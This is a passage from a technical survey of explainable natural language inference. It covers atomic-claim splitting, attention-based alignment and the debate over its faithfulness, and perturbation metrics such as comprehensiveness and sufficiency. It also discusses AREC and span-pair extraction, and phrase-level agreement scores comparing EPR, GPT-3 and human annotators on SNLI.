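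The systems also differ in how independently they judge each part. Stacey and colleagues reserve the term "atomic inference" for methods that judge each part without access to the others, so they exclude EPR. JEDI wouldn't qualify either, because its encoder reads the whole premise before the model labels any span.

### Splitting hypotheses into atomic claims

Recent work mostly divides hypotheses into atomic claims, which are complete sentences that each state one piece of information. A language model writes the claims, so each can stand alone, unlike a phrase such as "in a wetsuit". SLR-NLI's rules still apply because this work divides the hypothesis rather than the premise.

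Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split 1,000 SNLI hypotheses this way. In one example, the premise has a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". These are some of the claims and their labels:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people | entailment |
| The two people are men | contradiction |
| People are cutting grass | entailment |
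| They are cutting it by hand | contradiction |

The breakdown separates two conflicts that the sentence label merges. (The third label is generous, since people who ride a mower down a street needn't be cutting anything.)

Srikanth and Rudinger asked six language models to judge the hypotheses whole and then claim by claim. Computing the sentence label from the claim judgments lowered accuracy for all six, by 2 to 9 points. GPT-4o fell from 88.5% to 81.9%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the loss may differ for current ones.

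The models' claim labels were also consistent with their own sentence labels in only 74% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. They were consistent much less often when the sentence label was wrong. For the smaller of two Llama models, the rate was 88% on correct answers and 41% on incorrect ones. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, even if nobody uses the claims to compute the answer.

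Srikanth and Rudinger looked at 50 inconsistent cases and found several reasons why smaller claims are harder to judge. Splitting a hypothesis into claims can remove the link between a person in the hypothesis and the same person in the premise. It also produces odd sentences, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich", which hardly occur in SNLI. Finally, crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to express its label strongly, but a single claim often expresses it only partly.

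Training on claims helps with unfamiliar sentences of this kind. Huang built a training set of single claims from SNLI and fine-tuned a small DeBERTa on it. With summed probabilities, accuracy on the 149 test hypotheses with three claims rose from 76.5% to 86.6%. Under the strict rules, however, the same model found only 21% of the entailments in this group. These rules label a hypothesis as entailed only if every claim passes, so a model that accepted 90% of supported claims, with independent errors, would accept only 73% of hypotheses with three supported claims.

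The latest evidence suggests that judging claims separately causes the problem. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested SNLI hypotheses against the photographs instead of the captions. Judging each claim alone and applying the fixed rules did worse than leaving the hypothesis whole. Showing a model all the claims together, as parts of one hypothesis, did about as well as the whole hypothesis (75.7% against 75.4%). Letting the model split the hypothesis itself gave 76.5%.

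Their full system reaches 80.3%. It collects twelve predictions, made with and without splitting, and a trained classifier chooses the label from patterns such as the models' confidence and which of them agreed. The label therefore no longer follows from the claims by a rule that a reader could check.

It is also unsettled how finely to split a hypothesis. The program that Vethiappan and colleagues used left 64% of SNLI hypotheses as a single claim. Huang's left far more of them whole, while Srikanth and Rudinger's produced more than three claims per hypothesis on average. Splitting too little also causes errors. In fact-checking, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a statement with several parts, if left whole, is often judged supported when the evidence covers only some of them.

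### Only one side of the comparison

None of these systems pairs a part of the premise with a part of the hypothesis. For the fishing pair, SLR-NLI could report that "There is one man" contradicts the premise, but not that it conflicts with "several men". When the premise is a caption, the reader can quickly find the conflicting words. FGLR and JEDI instead pick out parts of the premise. They can identify the sale of the *Ottawa Sun* in 1988, but the reader must work out that the hypothesis has the wrong date and the right buyer.

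SLR-NLI's explanations are also harder to check because they don't identify the premise phrase that a span contradicts. If EPR paired "one man" with "a fishing net" and labeled them contradictory, anyone could see the mistake. If SLR-NLI labeled "There is one man" as contradicting something in the premise, the label would look right even if the detector had used only the span's wording. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that words associated with a label may still influence the span decisions.

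Popovič and Färber suggest that JEDI could be extended to divide the hypothesis too, because its design is based on programs that classify relations between two spans. This would restore the pairs of spans, but it would require training data that marks spans in both the premise and the hypothesis, and their synthetic rationales mark only the premise.

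## Attention and other alignment explanations of trained models

EPR and SLR-NLI are designed to give explanations, and they lose some accuracy as a result. Many other NLI models learn attention weights that link words across the two sentences as part of their ordinary training, so reading those weights as an alignment would not reduce accuracy. But the weights carry no labels for entailment, contradiction or neutral, and researchers have argued since 2019 about how much they explain about a model's predictions.

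### How co-attention links words

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, started from the idea that inference often needs only a comparison of small pieces. If Bob can't sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside, "It is sunny outside" must be false, and "thunder and lightning" and "sunny" are enough to show it. Their model uses co-attention, which means that each sentence attends to the other. It has three steps, where aᵢ is the vector of a premise word and bⱼ that of a hypothesis word:

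1. Attend. The model scores every word pair with eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ). A softmax turns the scores of one word into weights. For the hypothesis word bⱼ, the weighted average of the premise words is αⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ). Each premise word aᵢ gets an average βᵢ of the hypothesis words in the same way.
2. Compare. A network G reads each word together with its average: v₁ᵢ = G([aᵢ ; βᵢ]) and v₂ⱼ = G([bⱼ ; αⱼ]).
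3. Aggregate. The model adds up the results for each sentence, v₁ = Σᵢ v₁ᵢ and v₂ = Σⱼ v₂ⱼ, and a last network computes the sentence label from H([v₁ ; v₂]).

F, G and H are small neural networks that learn together from sentence labels. The model reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, the same score as a competing network with 3.4 million.

*Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows what the attention weights leave out. The premise is "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis is "People walk through a store". Suppose "store" scores 3 with "street", 1 with "car" and 0 with "passengers" (invented numbers, ignoring the other words). The weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so "store" is linked mainly to "street".

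The link between "street" and "store" is sensible, since both words describe where the people are. But if the hypothesis had "road" in place of "store", "street" would probably get a high weight too, even though it agrees with "road" and conflicts with "store". The weight measures only how relevant one word is to the other. The model computes agreement or conflict later, in G and H, and G's output is a vector of unlabeled numbers that goes straight into a sum. EPR's classifier gives a pair a label that a reader can inspect, but no step in this model does.

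An alignment can look plausible without explaining the model's prediction. Given "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and "The woman has her eyes open", the model predicted entailment. Parikh and colleagues say that many of its errors are like this, where it misses one critical word. A heatmap with a strong link between "closes" and "open" would look like a good explanation of a contradiction, although the model predicted entailment. The basic version also ignores word order, so it accepted "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence in which the horses do the pulling.

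### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention may mislead even when it is read only as a list of important words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

To check the first property, they compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word, and with the effect of leaving a word out. Their models read text with an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, so each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours. On SNLI, the average rank correlation with attention was about 0.4 for both measures, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For gradients, it rose to between 0.53 and 0.59 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder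 that treats each word separately. Mixing information from neighbouring words is therefore probably part of the problem, because the attention weight on a position then reflects more than one word.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace took trained models and replaced the attention weights while leaving everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that the two words can't both be the reason, so highlighting either one is misleading.

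Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, with the attention layer disconnected from the network that normally computes it. A review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust, and only one number has to stay the same in a classifier with two labels, so the search's success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that a second one does not make the first false.

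Their own experiments, on six classification datasets, were more demanding:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On the two news datasets this barely changed the scores (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so the models hardly needed attention there and its weights could explain little.
- They trained the same model eight times from different starting weights, to see how much attention varies without any interference. On one sentiment dataset it varied little. On a medical one, the variation was large enough to make the weights that Jain and Wallace had found less striking.
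- They trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. It minimised the difference between the predictions minus λ times the difference between the attention weights, so a larger λ put more pressure on the weights to differ.
- They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's.

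Wiegreffe and Pinter did find adversaries, and some matched the original accuracy. They concede that this is a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful explanation. But on every dataset except a medical one, the adversary's weights were of little help to the simple network, so the original weights did contain some information about which words matter. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position by altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Altering higher weights tended to affect the output more, but gradients often predicted the effect better than the size of the weight did.

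Neither side tested co-attention. Jain and Wallace included SNLI, but their model attended only from the hypothesis as a whole to the words of the premise, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI to future work. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) suggests that this omission matters, because equal attention weights hardly reduced performance in single-text classification but lowered it substantially in NLI. The paper argues that attention over a single text acts only as a gate on each word. When attention is computed from two vectors that both depend on the input, as in NLI, it correlates with other measures of importance. The case against attention is therefore weaker for NLI than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests.

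Recent work treats attention more cautiously. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the direct use of attention as an explanation as still debated, and instead builds the weights into established explanation methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts attention over sentences as a partial explanation, then removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

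*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why such a check is needed in language models. It studied instructions not to use a certain word. When the pressure to use the word was high, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it avoided it. "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The paper calls attention a routing signal, which differs from a record of what information the model used. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. It proposes shifting 16–24% of the attention inside a language model and testing whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

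### Testing an explanation by removing words

Most comparisons of explanations now use perturbation, which means changing the input and observing how the prediction responds. Two measures are standard. Let ŷ be the label the model predicts for an input x, and e the words the explanation picks out.

comprehensiveness = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without e)

sufficiency = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | e alone)

With invented probabilities for the fishing pair, the model gives contradiction 0.90, and the explanation is "several men" and "one man". If the probability falls to 0.35 without these phrases, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it is 0.82 when only these phrases remain, sufficiency is 0.08. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the words, and low sufficiency, because the words alone are nearly enough to produce it.

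The result depends on how many words the explanation may pick. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) accounts for this by repeating the test for the most important item, the two most important, and so on, and combining the results into one number. Some studies count how often the label changes or stays the same instead of measuring probabilities. In those studies, a *higher* sufficiency is better because it means the label stayed the same more often.

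Both measures delete words, which can break the grammar. Without its two phrases, the fishing pair becomes "helping each other pull in a fishing net" and "There is holding the net". Such sentences were not in the training data, so a drop in probability may come from the broken grammar and not from the loss of a reason. Replacing words with a blank marker keeps the sentence length but doesn't make the text natural. The problem is worse for sufficiency, which removes most of the input. Jain and Wallace, who used leave-one-out scores themselves, acknowledge that such measures are not enough to interpret a model. Comparing an explanation with the same number of random words helps, since deleting random words breaks the grammar too.

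Comprehensiveness also penalises an explanation when the input contains more than one good reason for the label. In Srikanth and Rudinger's lawn-mower example, the hypothesis contradicts the premise in two places. Removing one conflict leaves the other, so the predicted label may not change even if the model relied on both.

### AREC: finding the links that a prediction needs

Jiang and colleagues remove links instead of words. Their method, AREC, explains a trained co-attention model by searching for a small set of links that preserves the model's prediction. For the street and store example, AREC kept the links between "People" and "Passengers", "walk through" and "car driving", and "store" and "street".

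The search works on a mask Z, a grid with one cell for every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word. A cell is 1 if AREC keeps the link and 0 if it cuts it. AREC multiplies the attention weights by the mask, so the text stays intact and a cut link has a weight of zero. It looks for the mask with the lowest total loss, λ₀L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂:

- L₀ is fidelity, the distance between the model's scores for the three labels with and without the mask. If the scores were (−1.0, 3.0, 0.0) before and (−0.8, 2.7, 0.1) after, L₀ would be √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.37. This is stricter than asking for the same label, which many different masks could preserve.
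- L₁ is compactness, the number of links that AREC keeps. The three phrase pairs above use six cells, because "walk through" and "car driving" have two words each and make four links.
- L₂ is contiguity. It counts the two-by-two blocks of neighbouring cells in which exactly three links remain. If AREC kept only three of the four links between "walk through" and "car driving", L₂ would rise by one. This favours rectangles in the grid, and a rectangle links one span to another.

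λ₀ is 1. The other two weights are 0.15 multiplied by the share of trial masks that preserve the predicted label, so readability counts for little until the explanation preserves the prediction. The example has 11 × 6 = 66 cells, counting full stops, and therefore 2⁶⁶ possible masks. AREC can't try them all, so it treats each cell as a random variable and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

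Jiang and colleagues tested three models trained on SNLI: Parikh and colleagues' model; ESIM, which adds LSTMs before and after co-attention; and BERT. They kept a growing share of the links, most important first, and added up how far the label scores moved from the original scores. They call this total the area over the reservation curve, and lower is better. BNLI is a test set whose sentence pairs differ by one word or phrase.

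| Model | Links ranked by | SNLI | BNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | raw attention | 0.60 | 0.46 | **0.48** |
| Parikh and colleagues | AREC | **0.47** | **0.42** | 0.60 |
| ESIM | raw attention | **0.24** | **0.55** | **0.51** |
| ESIM | AREC | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| BERT | raw attention | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| BERT | AREC | **0.43** | **0.47** | **0.53** |

AREC beats raw attention in five of the nine comparisons, including all three for BERT, but loses all three for ESIM. BERT has many layers and attention heads, each with its own weights, so there is no single grid of attention weights to read, and a method that searches for one is more useful. Raw attention did surprisingly well overall. On SNLI it beat leave-one-out and gradients for all three models, and gradients scored as badly as 1.77 for BERT. Raw attention's results fit the earlier finding that attention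 is more informative when a task has two sentences.

AREC's clearer advantage is in readability. To get within a small margin of AREC's fidelity on SNLI, raw attention had to keep 28% of the links in BERT, while AREC kept 6%. In ESIM the figures were 9% and 5%. Two annotators rated explanations of 300 pairs from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to read and follow. For BERT, they gave AREC 3.98 and raw attention 2.19. These ratings are better evidence of readability than compactness and contiguity, because AREC optimises those two properties directly, as Jiang and colleagues admit.

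AREC explains a prediction only by links between premise words and hypothesis words, so it cannot show a reason that lies in one sentence. In BERT, its mask cuts only the attention between premise words and hypothesis words. The marker from which BERT computes the label can still attend to every word in both sentences. If BERT predicted contradiction just because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", cutting every link might change little, and AREC could return a nearly empty grid or a few links that didn't matter to the prediction.

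Like raw attention, AREC does not label the relation between the words it links. It finds that the link between "street" and "store" helps preserve the contradiction, but the reader has to infer that the two conflict.

### Right answers from wrong links, and a repair

Having found AREC reasonably faithful, Jiang and colleagues used it to check whether models reach their answers through sensible links. The model of Parikh and colleagues got 96.9% of the HANS entailments right, but human judges accepted the links behind its answers only 41.7% of the time. They accepted BERT's links 94% of the time, though its accuracy on these pairs was almost the same. ESIM was more accurate than the model of Parikh and colleagues on SNLI, 87.8% against 85.0%, but its links agreed less well with the words that people had highlighted in contradictions.

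On the HANS pairs that are not entailments, all three models tended to link identical words. Given "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", they linked "doctor" to "doctor" and "president" to "president" and, with everything matched, predicted entailment. They should have compared the sentences by who gives the advice and who receives it.

Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a semantic-role labeller on both sentences and masked every link except those between identical predicates (here, "advised") and between phrases with the same role. This forces the model to compare "the president" with "the doctor", since each is the subject of "advised" in its sentence. They changed nothing else and did not retrain the models. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS before and after masking, grouped by how the hypothesis is made from the premise.

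| Model | Words rearranged | Unbroken run of words | Complete grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | 2.7 → 88.2 | 1.8 → 25.9 | 3.0 → 3.3 |
| ESIM | 0.2 → 99.1 | 0.1 → 32.3 | 4.2 → 5.3 |
| BERT | 43.0 → 96.3 | 2.9 → 29.4 | 3.8 → 0.2 |

Accuracy on the entailments stayed above 93% in every group, so the models had not begun to reject everything. The repair fails when the error has a cause other than mismatched roles. For example, "If the doctor advised the president, the lawyer left" doesn't entail "The doctor advised the president", but the doctor and the president have the same roles in both, so the mask allows the links that lead to the error.

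The first column is some of the strongest evidence that alignment inside a trained NLI model affects its predictions, because changing the links changed the answers in the expected direction. Jiang and colleagues also take it as evidence that AREC is faithful. That evidence is indirect, since the new mask comes from the role labeller, but they did use AREC to find the fault.

### Do models rely on the pairs that people mark?

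Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, built SpanEx, a dataset of span pairs that people marked in SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER and labelled as synonyms, antonyms or more general terms. They fine-tuned six models of the BERT and RoBERTa families and measured how much each model's prediction depended on the marked spans.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the human-annotated span pairs with two baselines. One took a random span from each sentence. The other kept one human-annotated span and replaced its partner with a random one, to test whether the pair matters or only one of its spans. Because the annotators had not ranked their pairs, the researchers removed all pairs of one type together and divided the effect by the number of words removed.

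The pairs that ought to decide the label are antonyms for contradiction, synonyms or a more general hypothesis phrase for entailment, and a more specific hypothesis phrase for neutral. For the shortest meaningful spans, these pairs always had higher comprehensiveness than random spans, and higher than the half-random pairs except for entailment in SNLI. The models depended most on pairs that all three annotators had marked. With longer spans, the pattern held for contradiction and neutral in SNLI but not in FEVER, where the baselines mostly scored higher, perhaps because long spans contain many words that don't matter.

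The exception for entailment may be due more to the measure than to the models, because comprehensiveness suits conflicting phrases better than matching ones. Suppose the hypothesis is "There are some men holding the net". Removing "pull in a fishing net" from the premise and "holding the net" from the hypothesis leaves two sentences about men, which is still an entailment. Removing the premise phrase and a random word of the hypothesis instead leaves "holding the net" without support, and the label should move to neutral. When the phrases match, removing a half-random pair can therefore change the prediction more than removing the true pair.

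Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that models and people share an inductive bias, a tendency to rely on the same kinds of evidence. Their results support this conclusion about which words matter, but don't establish that a model treats "several men" and "one man" as opposites, because it could need both phrases for some other reason.

### Extracting span pairs from attention

People can't mark every input, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to extract span pairs from the model:

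1. They take the last layer of attention and choose the head that contributes most to the predicted label. Averaging the heads would mix different kinds of relation.
2. They keep only the weights between words of different sentences. This gives a network with premise words on one side and hypothesis words on the other.
3. The Louvain algorithm, which people normally use to find communities in social networks, divides the words into groups with strong links inside the group and weak links outside it.
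4. Neighbouring words in the same group and sentence form a span. Each premise span in a group makes a pair with each hypothesis span, and the pair's score is the sum of the attention weights between their words.

Models kept their predictions much more often with the three best pairs as the explanation than with the random or half-random pairs. Sufficiency was also slightly better than the baselines', but comprehensiveness was clearly worse. The extracted pairs were thus often enough for the model to reach its prediction, but it could usually do so without them too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call the success modest. The spans can also begin or end in the middle of a phrase, and they are not labelled with a relation, so this method finds neither EPR's phrases nor its labels.

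### Words, word pairs or span pairs

An explanation that picks pairs of spans includes more words than one that picks single words, and more words usually have a larger effect. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, corrected for this by counting the words in the best span pairs for each input, then adding single words or word pairs to the other explanations until they had the same number.

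They computed each type of explanation from attention, from integrated gradients (gradients summed as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text), and from Shapley values (a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words). They built the span pairs with the Louvain method. Applying the three methods to two models (BERT and BART) and two datasets (SNLI and FEVER) gives twelve comparisons.

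| Property | Result in the twelve comparisons |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | single words best in 7, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | span pairs best in 7, single words in 3 |
| Helping another model predict the label | span pairs best in 9 |

Span pairs never scored best on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute this to words that a span includes for coherence but that add nothing to the prediction. The sufficiency result is less certain because higher values are better under their formula, but lower values are better according to their chart captions.

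For the last row, they trained a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions, with the explanation marked in the input. Span pairs improved the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. This suggests that the pairs carry information about the first model's predictions, but the second model also received them at test time and may have used patterns that are meaningless to people.

Span pairs also came closest to the pairs people had marked. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs built from attention scored 57.4, compared with 37.0 for word pairs and 33.8 for random span pairs. But span pairs built from Shapley values scored only 30.2, below random, so grouping words into spans doesn't help if the underlying scores link the wrong words. Picking the right words was also much easier than pairing them. When Sun and colleagues compared only the words, not the pairs, the attention-based explanations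 scored 78 to 80, and random choices already scored 75 to 77.

The comparison covers two fairly small models, and no independent study has repeated it. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the comparison and adds the view that no single form of explanation or measure is adequate for every task.

### When better agreement comes with less dependence

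Large language models can also explain an answer by quoting parts of the input as evidence for it. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B for a label, evidence copied from the input, and a short explanation. They translated e-SNLI and two other datasets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and requested each explanation once in the language of the input and once in English. The evidence always stayed in the input language, so they could directly compare its effect on the prediction.

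In these tests, comprehensiveness is the share of labels that change when the evidence is hidden, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only the evidence remains. The table gives Qwen's results on e-SNLI. Agreement is the overlap with human evidence, from 0 to 1.

| Input | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.719 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
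| Hindi | English | 0.461 | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.488 | 0.398 | 0.375 |
| Bengali | English | 0.419 | 0.451 | 0.507 |

People would find the evidence given with the English explanations more fitting, but the model's predictions depended on it less. Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while accuracy hardly changed. Agreement with people changed less consistently, rising in six of the eight combinations on e-SNLI but often falling on hate speech, where the evidence lost slang and slurs.

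In one Hindi example, the premise says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The hypothesis is that she used an umbrella because of the rain. With a Hindi explanation, Qwen cited both the rain and the woman taking the umbrella, and hiding them changed its answer from entailment to neutral. With an English explanation, it cited only the rain, and hiding it did not change the answer.

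Banerjee and colleagues interpret the pattern as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model selects evidence that neatly supports a decision it reached on other grounds. The result is a reason not to use human agreement as a test of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued on principle. The two measures could also be read another way, because both count label changes. If asking for English made the model's labels more stable whenever words were hidden, comprehensiveness would fall and sufficiency would rise even with equally good evidence. Hiding random spans of the same length under both instructions would help to separate the two readings.

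## Agreement with human phrase annotation

If EPR labelled "pull in a fishing net" and "holding the net" as a contradiction, readers would reject the explanation even if the sentence label was correct. Having people label the same phrases is one way to measure how often a system makes such mistakes. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, good agreement with their labels is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. Poor agreement still matters, because the explanations would give readers a false idea of how the two sentences are related.

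### Two small test sets

Earlier work had evaluated explainable NLI systems by sentence-level accuracy or by discussing a few examples, so Wu and colleagues collected phrase annotations. Three researchers from their laboratory annotated 100 sentence pairs drawn at random from SNLI. Annotators either matched a phrase in the premise with the corresponding phrase in the hypothesis and labelled the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, or marked a single phrase as unaligned, until every phrase had a label. Wu and colleagues did not use crowd workers because people unfamiliar with NLI had agreed too little with each other in a preliminary study.

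The annotators knew the SNLI label of each sentence pair. This helps keep the phrase labels consistent with the sentence label, but it may also lead annotators to defend a wrong label. For example, EPR labelled the phrases "looking" and "admiring" as neutral in a sentence pair that SNLI labels as entailment. EPR also predicted neutral for the whole pair, which Wu and colleagues consider the better answer. An annotator who had seen the SNLI label might well label the two verbs as entailment, and EPR's neutral label for them would then count as a mistake.

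Wu and colleagues also annotated 100 MNLI pairs, but the neutral pairs often had few related phrases. For example, one premise is "If you still want to join, it might be worked", and its hypothesis says that membership is the only way something could work. The annotators also had low agreement on which phrases were neutral. Wu and colleagues therefore left the neutral label out of the MNLI evaluation, which left 60 pairs labeled entailment or contradiction.

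### The phrasal reasoning F-score

The phrasal reasoning F-score measures how far the words that a model puts under a label overlap with the words that an annotator puts under it. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also chose, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also chose. Wu and colleagues calculate both separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and then combine the two sides with a geometric mean:

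P = √(P of premise × P of hypothesis)

R = √(R of premise × R of hypothesis)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the premise is "A kid in red is playing in a garden" and the hypothesis is "A child in red is watching TV in the bedroom". The annotator has labelled one pair of phrases, "A kid in red" and "A child in red", as entailment. The table shows how four possible model answers would score.

| Model's entailment pair | P | R | F |
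|---|---|---|---|
| A kid in red / A child in red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A kid / A child in red | 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A kid in red / watching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in a garden / in the bedroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, every word the model chose is correct, so precision is 1. The model found two of the four premise words and all four hypothesis words, so recall is √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, and F is 2 × 0.71 / 1.71 = 0.83. In the third row, the premise phrase is right, but the hypothesis side scores zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. In the last row, the model's "in" does not match the "in" of "in red" because the score compares positions in the sentence. Published scores are multiplied by 100, so 0.83 becomes 83.

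The score pools all the words under each label, so it doesn't depend on how finely the model divides the sentences into phrases. A model that splits the annotated pair into two entailments, "a kid" with "a child" and "in red" with "in red", still scores 1. This is sensible because people disagree about where phrases begin and end. But a model would also score 1 if it paired "a kid" with "in red" and "in red" with "a child" and labelled both pairs as entailment.

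Wu and colleagues add up the word counts of all sentence pairs in a test set before calculating precision and recall, which makes the score more lenient. Suppose every phrase has four words. A model gets one sentence pair exactly right, and in a second pair it selects the correct premise phrase but the wrong hypothesis phrase. Its precision is 8/8 for the premises and 4/8 for the hypotheses, so P is 0.71, although only half of its phrase pairs are correct.

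Unaligned phrases have one F-score for the premise and another for the hypothesis. The mean F-score is the average of these two and the three scores for entailment, contradiction and neutral.

Wu and colleagues score a model against each of the three trained annotators and average the results. They also score the annotators against each other, which gives a mean of 71.02 on SNLI. A realistic target for a model is therefore about 71. Even a model that copied one annotator exactly would reach only about 81, since it would score 100 against that person and about 71 against the other two.

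### Results on SNLI

| System | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Unaligned, premise | Unaligned, hypothesis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 84.71 | 71.01 | 55.12 | 82.46 | 61.80 | 71.02 |
| EPR, best phrase labels | 82.44 | 44.10 | 44.69 | 76.61 | 51.80 | 59.93 |
| EPR, best sentence accuracy | 69.91 | 39.97 | 43.31 | 76.61 | 51.80 | 56.32 |
| Sentence-label training | 62.40 | 34.76 | 37.04 | 76.61 | 51.80 | 52.52 |
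| GPT-3 | 53.75 | 58.00 | 16.12 | 52.24 | 31.08 | 42.24 |
| Word-level natural logic | 62.72 | 17.49 | 1.50 | 66.22 | 0.00 | 29.59 |

EPR's four versions have means between 56 and 60. The version with the best phrase labels agrees with the annotators on entailment almost as well as they agree with each other, but its agreement on contradiction is 27 points lower than theirs. The gap on contradiction matters more because under EPR's rules a single contradictory phrase pair decides the sentence label, and a reader will look at that pair first. We would expect a low score if EPR sometimes learned to attribute a contradiction to the wrong pair, which training through a maximum allows. Pairing errors could also cause it.

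The most useful comparison is with sentence-label training, in which Wu and colleagues used EPR's phrases and pairs but trained the classifier as if every phrase pair had the label of the whole sentence pair. In the fishing example, the classifier would learn that "pull in a fishing net" contradicts "holding the net". Some of these errors cancel out over many examples, and the system labels 85.76% of the sentence pairs correctly.

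Sentence-label training uses the same phrase pairs as EPR, so its two scores for unaligned phrases are identical to EPR's. On the other three labels, it averages 44.7, while the two versions of EPR in the table average 57.1 and 51.1. Training through the fuzzy logic formulas therefore improves agreement by about 6 to 12 points over copying the sentence label onto each phrase pair.

The word-level model is the 2020 natural-logic system of Feng, Zheng and colleagues. To score it, Wu and colleagues linked each hypothesis word to the premise word with the most attention and merged the seven relations into three labels. The model was not designed for this conversion, which discards all but the strongest link. It also cannot leave a hypothesis word unaligned, so it necessarily scores zero on unaligned hypothesis words. But these limitations don't explain why it labels contradictions so badly. Its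 mean is even lower than that of EPR with randomly paired phrases.

### GPT-3 and newer language models

For the GPT-3 test, Wu and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version from 2022. They gave it two worked examples and had it list the phrases of a new sentence pair under five headings, one for each score. GPT-3 was the best system on contradiction, 14 points ahead of EPR, although it had no training on SNLI labels for this test. It did badly on neutral phrases and on unaligned ones.

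GPT-3's low mean understates the quality of its labels. On entailment, contradiction and neutral alone, it averages 42.6, only two points below sentence-label training. Much of the remaining gap in the overall mean comes from unaligned phrases, where agreement depends partly on annotators' conventions that two examples may not be enough to convey.

Wu and colleagues concluded that phrasal reasoning is challenging for pretrained language models, but this is out of date as a general claim because far stronger models now exist. GPT-3's score of 42.24 is only of historical interest, and no newer model appears to have a published score on these phrases. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares newer models, including o3-mini, with people at marking spans in tasks such as finding propaganda techniques in news text, but these tasks don't involve pairing phrases or deciding whether one follows from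 another.

### How much 100 sentence pairs can show

Wu and colleagues report that EPR's lead over the best competing system is about nine to eleven times the standard deviation of its mean score, and that the chance of such a lead arising by accident is practically zero. But this standard deviation comes from retraining EPR and testing it on the same 100 sentence pairs each time, so it doesn't reflect how much the scores would change with a different 100 pairs.

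That second kind of variation could be large. About a third of SNLI pairs are contradictions, so the contradiction scores depend on roughly 33 sentence pairs. With so few pairs, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Comparing systems on the same sentences removes some of this uncertainty, but confirming GPT-3's lead on contradiction would still require a larger test. The 27-point gap between EPR and the annotators is more likely to be real.

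Agreement was also much lower when EPR got the sentence label wrong. For the version with the highest sentence accuracy, the mean F-score was 58.68 on pairs it labelled correctly and 37.58 on the others. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their induction rules, but part of the drop is automatic. The annotators knew when a pair was a contradiction and would normally mark a contradictory phrase pair in it. If EPR predicts entailment for that pair, it has usually not labelled any phrases as contradictory, so it disagrees with the annotators.

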